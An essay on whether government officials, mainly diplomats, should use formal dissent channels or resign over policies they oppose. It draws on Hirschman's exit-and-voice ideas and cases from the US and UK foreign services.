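Hirschman thought that people who cannot leave sometimes still have power. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later essay with the same title as his book, Hirschman (1980) pointed to the Republican activists who helped nominate Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats who helped nominate George McGovern in 1972. They were too far from the centre to defect to the other party, so they put their energy into controlling their own. But party activists can elect delegates, whereas the Secretary can reject even a forceful cable from a diplomat who has nowhere else to go.

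### Does the channel persuade people to wait?

Harry Kopp, the former diplomat who criticised mass dissents in 2017, believes that the Dissent Channel keeps resignations down. Hall Hall reports that he contrasts the few people who resigned over Iraq with the hundreds who left during the Vietnam War. The comparison is weak evidence for the channel's effect. The Vietnam War lasted much longer, and Berndt and Holzer note that 39 Foreign Service officers died in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1965 and 1975. Many could have left for reasons a dissent cable would not have addressed.

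Officials can put off resigning for reasons unrelated to a dissent channel. Ann Wright began drafting her resignation letter over Iraq after Colin Powell's speech to the UN on 5 February 2003, six weeks before she sent it. But she said she was waiting to see whether the United States would keep working through the Security Council, not for the department's reply. Carne Ross, Britain's Iraq expert at the UN until 2002, had no comparable channel and waited far longer. He drafted several resignation letters but did not send one until 2004.

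Leaders may still prefer dissent to resignation because it causes less trouble. In his later essay, Hirschman recalled suggesting that managers encourage whichever reaction threatens them least. He also took the more charitable view that an organisation needs both exit and voice to find out what is going wrong, but can fall apart with too much of either. So a channel that prevents some resignations is not necessarily harmful. But Hirschman thought Americans in high office resigned much too rarely.

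One of the diplomats who resigned over Iraq wrote in The Foreign Service Journal in 2013 that resigning had seemed a better way to publicise the objection than "going through the Dissent Channel", and that it still seemed so ten years later. Eric Rubin, who signed the Bosnia letter and stayed, told Hall Hall that people who resign may become a "One Day Wonder" and then have no further influence. A resignation can make an objection public, as the first diplomat wanted, without meeting Rubin's test of changing the policy.

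Waiting 30 to 60 working days does little to weaken an official's threat to leave if they really intend to go afterward. It could even help by giving the department time to offer something before they go. An open-ended wait is much worse, because each month the official stays is further evidence that they will accept the policy.

### Why Hall Hall stayed once and left later

Hall Hall faced the choice twice. From 2004 to 2006 she ran the Foreign Office's human rights work while campaigners accused Britain of using information that other countries had obtained by torture. She wrote to the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, and other senior officials. Straw came to see her and assured her he had registered her concerns, but nobody told her plainly that the accusation was false. Colleagues left her out of counter-terrorism discussions during her last few months in the job. She never considered resigning,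 and moved to a post in Delhi.

In 2018 she went to Washington to explain Brexit to Americans. She did not support leaving the European Union, but she accepted the referendum result and felt no conflict for the first year. After Boris Johnson became Prime Minister in July 2019, she thought her official talking points had become dishonest, especially about the risks to peace in Northern Ireland. In September she made a formal complaint that the talking points broke the civil service's rules on integrity and impartiality.

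The complaint achieved more than her letter to Straw had. Within a few weeks the Foreign Office told her that a career civil servant, not a political adviser, would give final approval to the talking points. The talking points improved a little, but Johnson and his ministers kept using the old lines, and her audiences kept asking why the Prime Minister was saying something different. She resigned on 3 December, after 33 years as a diplomat.

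She left after an objection that changed a procedure, though she had stayed after an earlier one that got her little more than a polite conversation. Her own part in the policy seems to have mattered more to her than how well her objections were answered. In the earlier job she had also drafted what she calls "weaselly" statements about torture, but she could still do useful work on human rights elsewhere, whereas in Washington her job was to explain Brexit.

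Waxman had a better reason to keep arguing. He thought the Bush administration was wrong to deny captured fighters the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions, yet had to defend that position in public. But officials were still debating the policy, Congress was considering legislation and detainees had gone to court. "My policy views were being stymied, but I wasn't being silenced," he said. Congress set minimum standards of treatment in 2005, and the Supreme Court ruled against the administration the next year. It is hard to know how much Waxman contributed, but he was right that the question was still open.

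Taylor and Ross both regret waiting. Taylor says he and like-minded colleagues talked Trump out of many bad ideas in the first year but stayed too long after that. Ross calls his delay "cowardice", which seems harsh, since he feared that the government would destroy him. He had also told himself that ministers might have intelligence he had not seen. That can be a sensible thought, and would have been for the diplomats in Dhaka who knew nothing of Nixon's opening to China. It was less convincing from Ross, who had worked on Iraq for four years and had asked his colleagues whether the evidence had changed.

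Hall Hall admits that her interviewees may have made their decisions sound better than they were. People who stayed for years and achieved nothing are also less likely to give interviews about it.

### Duty, record or excuse

One moral argument for dissenting and staying is that an adviser's duty is to give honest advice, while elected politicians decide. Hall Hall was content with this arrangement for most of her career. Kurt Volker, who resigned as Trump's envoy to Ukraine in 2019, told her that dissenters can speak up and have a clear conscience but cannot expect to change the policy. Steve Walker similarly argues that disagreement with a policy may not justify resigning. If everyone left after losing an argument, ministers would soon have only people who agreed with them.

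This defends officials who stay when they think a policy is unwise. It is a much weaker defense for those who think they are helping to do something terrible, because giving honest advice does not excuse what they do afterward. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reports that Harris resigned over Bosnia because the policy was "something I couldn't participate in". He did not say that his superiors had refused to listen.

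The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Resign from the State Department?* quotes the political scientist William Felice, who asked whether officials have a duty to resign if the government ignores them. Being ignored doesn't seem enough to create such a duty. An official can reasonably stay after their advice on a trade deal goes unread. Having to keep misleading people is a reason to resign, even if the minister reads every memo.

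People who resign can deceive themselves too. Hirschman quotes a 1971 book on ethical investing, which advised universities to sell their shares in a harmful company only after trying to change it, and warned that selling can encourage "illusions about moral purity". Someone else will own the shares, just as someone else will take the diplomat's job. But unlike shareholders, who do not have to make the product, diplomats who stay often have to carry out the policy.

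Dissenters may also want to leave a record for later investigators or historians. George Kenney regretted not doing so over Bosnia. Wanting a record is a good reason to write a cable but not to stay, because the cable remains on file even if its author resigns the following week.

A written record of dissent is sometimes useful immediately. When the White House wanted to bus migrants with criminal records to cities run by Democrats, Taylor emailed senior officials his lawyers' advice that it would be illegal. He says nobody answered because nobody wanted to be on record asking him to go ahead. A cable that calls a lawful policy unwise would not frighten officials in the same way.

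Dissent is most likely to become an excuse when writing it feels like an achievement. Hirschman observed that working for a good policy can be "the next best thing to having that policy". He was explaining why people enjoy protests, but a diplomat could get the same satisfaction from a well-argued cable and then find it easier to keep defending the policy. James Thomson described something similar among people who had doubts about Vietnam. Andrea Cristancho, who co-wrote the USAID cable, told The Foreign Service Journal that principled dissent "can be an act of commitment, not conflict". That can be true, but the people most committed to an institution may also find it hardest to tell when they should leave.

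Some people stay for reasons unrelated to influence. Patricia McArdle, a senior diplomat who opposed the Iraq war, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2023) that she had lacked the courage of those who resigned, and that people must consider the effect on their families. This explanation is more honest than pretending that a dissent cable might have stopped the war. She was at peace with her decision to stay.

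### Deciding before the reply arrives

Officials should decide what answer would justify staying before they send a dissent, because afterwards almost any courteous reply can look like progress. The consular officer in the example might decide to stay if, within 60 working days, the department agrees to review the rule or gives a reason the officer had not considered, and to ask for a transfer if the reply only repeats the policy. The deadline should be earlier if the policy will do most of its harm before then.

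The standard for a worthwhile dissent channel can be modest. Warren Christopher told the Bosnia signers that he already knew their arguments and had taken them into account, and Rubin considered that a fair hearing. Stephen Walker, who resigned, described leaders who "know what we think" but "don't care or trust us", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2022). A fair hearing is no substitute for a change of policy if that is what an official needs, but an official who wants only a hearing has no reason to feel cheated when the policy stays the same.

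It also matters who could grant the request. If only the President can, a sympathetic Secretary is not much of a reason to wait, as the signers of the Syria dissent cable found.

The most useful test is probably whether the official could do the job for another year if the dissent were rejected. If so, the official should stay and can treat the channel as a bonus. Otherwise, the official should send the cable and immediately start looking for another post, inside or outside government. Having somewhere to go makes it easier to leave on the chosen date and makes any threat to leave more believable.

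Deadlines are easy to move, so officials would be wise to tell a trusted friend the date, without revealing what is in the cable. A good reason to extend the deadline would be a specific event that could change the policy, such as the votes and court cases Waxman was waiting for. A friendly meeting would not be enough. Officials should also decide what they will refuse to do in the meantime. An official may be able to tolerate twelve weeks of writing background papers, but not even one week of telling the public things they believe to be false.
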